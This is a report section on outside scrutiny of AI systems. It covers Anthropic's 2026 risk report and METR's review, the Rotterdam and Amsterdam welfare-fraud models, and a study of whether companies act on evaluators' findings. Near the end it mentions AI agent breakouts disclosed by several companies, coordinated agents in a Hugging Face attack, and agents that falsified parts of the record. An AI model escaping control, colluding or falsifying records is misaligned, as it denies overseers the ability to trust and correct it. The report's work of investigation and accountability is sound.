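Anthropic's next report, in August, kept the risk at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the document, says the company was noticeably less confident in that rating because its models had become too capable for its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI.

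On 5 November, METR published a review of that section of the August report, which it thought understated the acceleration. The same day, it published its own assessment, for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

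The two "twice as fast" figures measure different things. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with that of a hypothetical company without AI help. METR compared recent progress in the models with earlier progress, and credited AI with most of the difference. The August report covered the period up to July, while METR's assessment describes October. Both figures could therefore be right, even though METR's criticism of the report stands.

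Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from working out how much of the disagreement remains after allowing for this. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could publish message counts, error rates and the results of their completeness test, so readers could judge the work. In this case, readers have only a conclusion and a company's account, both from people who saw the evidence.

Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The company and its reviewer now agreed more about what to do, though not necessarily about what had already happened.

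### Welfare-fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Two older cases show how much more an investigator can learn when the model is simple and the whole of it is available.

Until 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an analysis of the model in March 2023. Lighthouse had requested similar records from authorities across Europe, and most disclosed far less. Rotterdam handed over the list of variables, evaluations of the model's performance and the handbook its data scientists used. Faced with possible court action under freedom-of-information law, it supplied the model itself. The reporters also obtained the training data, which described 12,707 past investigations.

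The model combined 500 decision trees, which are branching series of simple tests, and used 315 facts about each person. The reporters invented welfare recipients, changed one fact at a time and recalculated the score. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch could all raise the score. Unlike a language model, the model always gave the same score for the same facts, so a single rerun measured the exact effect of a change.

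The training data helped explain those tendencies. Some groups, including young people, appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. The labels did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, and some of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective impressions. Investigators could not have discovered this by testing the system through an ordinary user's screen.

The reporters could learn from the model why a person had a high score, but not what an investigator then did at that person's home. No one could tell how much fraud existed among people the city had never investigated.

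Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications for closer examination. Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on it in June 2025. The city gave them access to several versions of the model and to results from a live pilot, so they could follow its development as well as its final form.

Smart Check used only 15 facts about an applicant and left out obvious ones such as gender and nationality. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that essentially adds up a separate contribution from each fact:

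score = baseline + contribution of fact 1 + … + contribution of fact 15

Anyone with the table of contributions can see which facts raised a person's score and by how much, so they can fully answer question 3, about the computation, for this model.

That did not make the system fair. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The city adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap in the tests shrank. In the 2023 pilot on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it. The formula showed how each score was calculated, but it was not enough to explain why the bias had changed direction between the tests and the pilot.

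The insurer's risk score is probably much like Rotterdam's, so an investigator with the model file could calculate exactly how much two earlier claims had raised it. The agent that turned the score into a refusal is more like OpenAI's agents, so the investigator would have to rely on transcripts and reruns to examine it.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An accurate reconstruction does little good unless it leads to change. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for evidence of such change. They collected 449 evaluation reports on leading AI models, written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations and published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

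The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then searched for company responses, such as model changes, new safeguards or access restrictions. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding.

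The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. The strict definition makes sense for a study of accountability, because outsiders can't rely on a repair they can't see. But the true rate of repair could be a good deal higher, and outsiders can't tell from public documents how much.

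The researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that just one case involved binding action. They compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as food, drugs, transport and finance, and conclude that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. The agreement behind the Hugging Face inquiry included no such follow-up, because OpenAI's planned repairs were outside its scope.

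### Why these cases may not be typical

All the cases in this section became public because the organisations involved allowed it. OpenAI invited investigators, Anthropic shared its data, and the two Dutch cities disclosed more than most authorities would. Organisations with poorer or more damaging records have more reason to refuse. These cases therefore can't show how often investigators get what they need, and they probably make access look easier than it is.

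These case reports also can't show how common such incidents are. According to The Next Web, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's example may have prompted them to look for incidents or to disclose ones they already knew about. Either way, the number of known incidents depended on more than how many had happened. One question that OpenAI and METR left out was whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern.

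The cases also include no comparison in which a second team received fewer transcripts, to see whether it would reach the same conclusions about OpenAI's agents. The closest comparison is between what the investigators knew earlier and later. With about 285 transcripts, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and they learned only on the last visit that agents had falsified parts of the record. They would have missed both if they had stopped after the planned two days.
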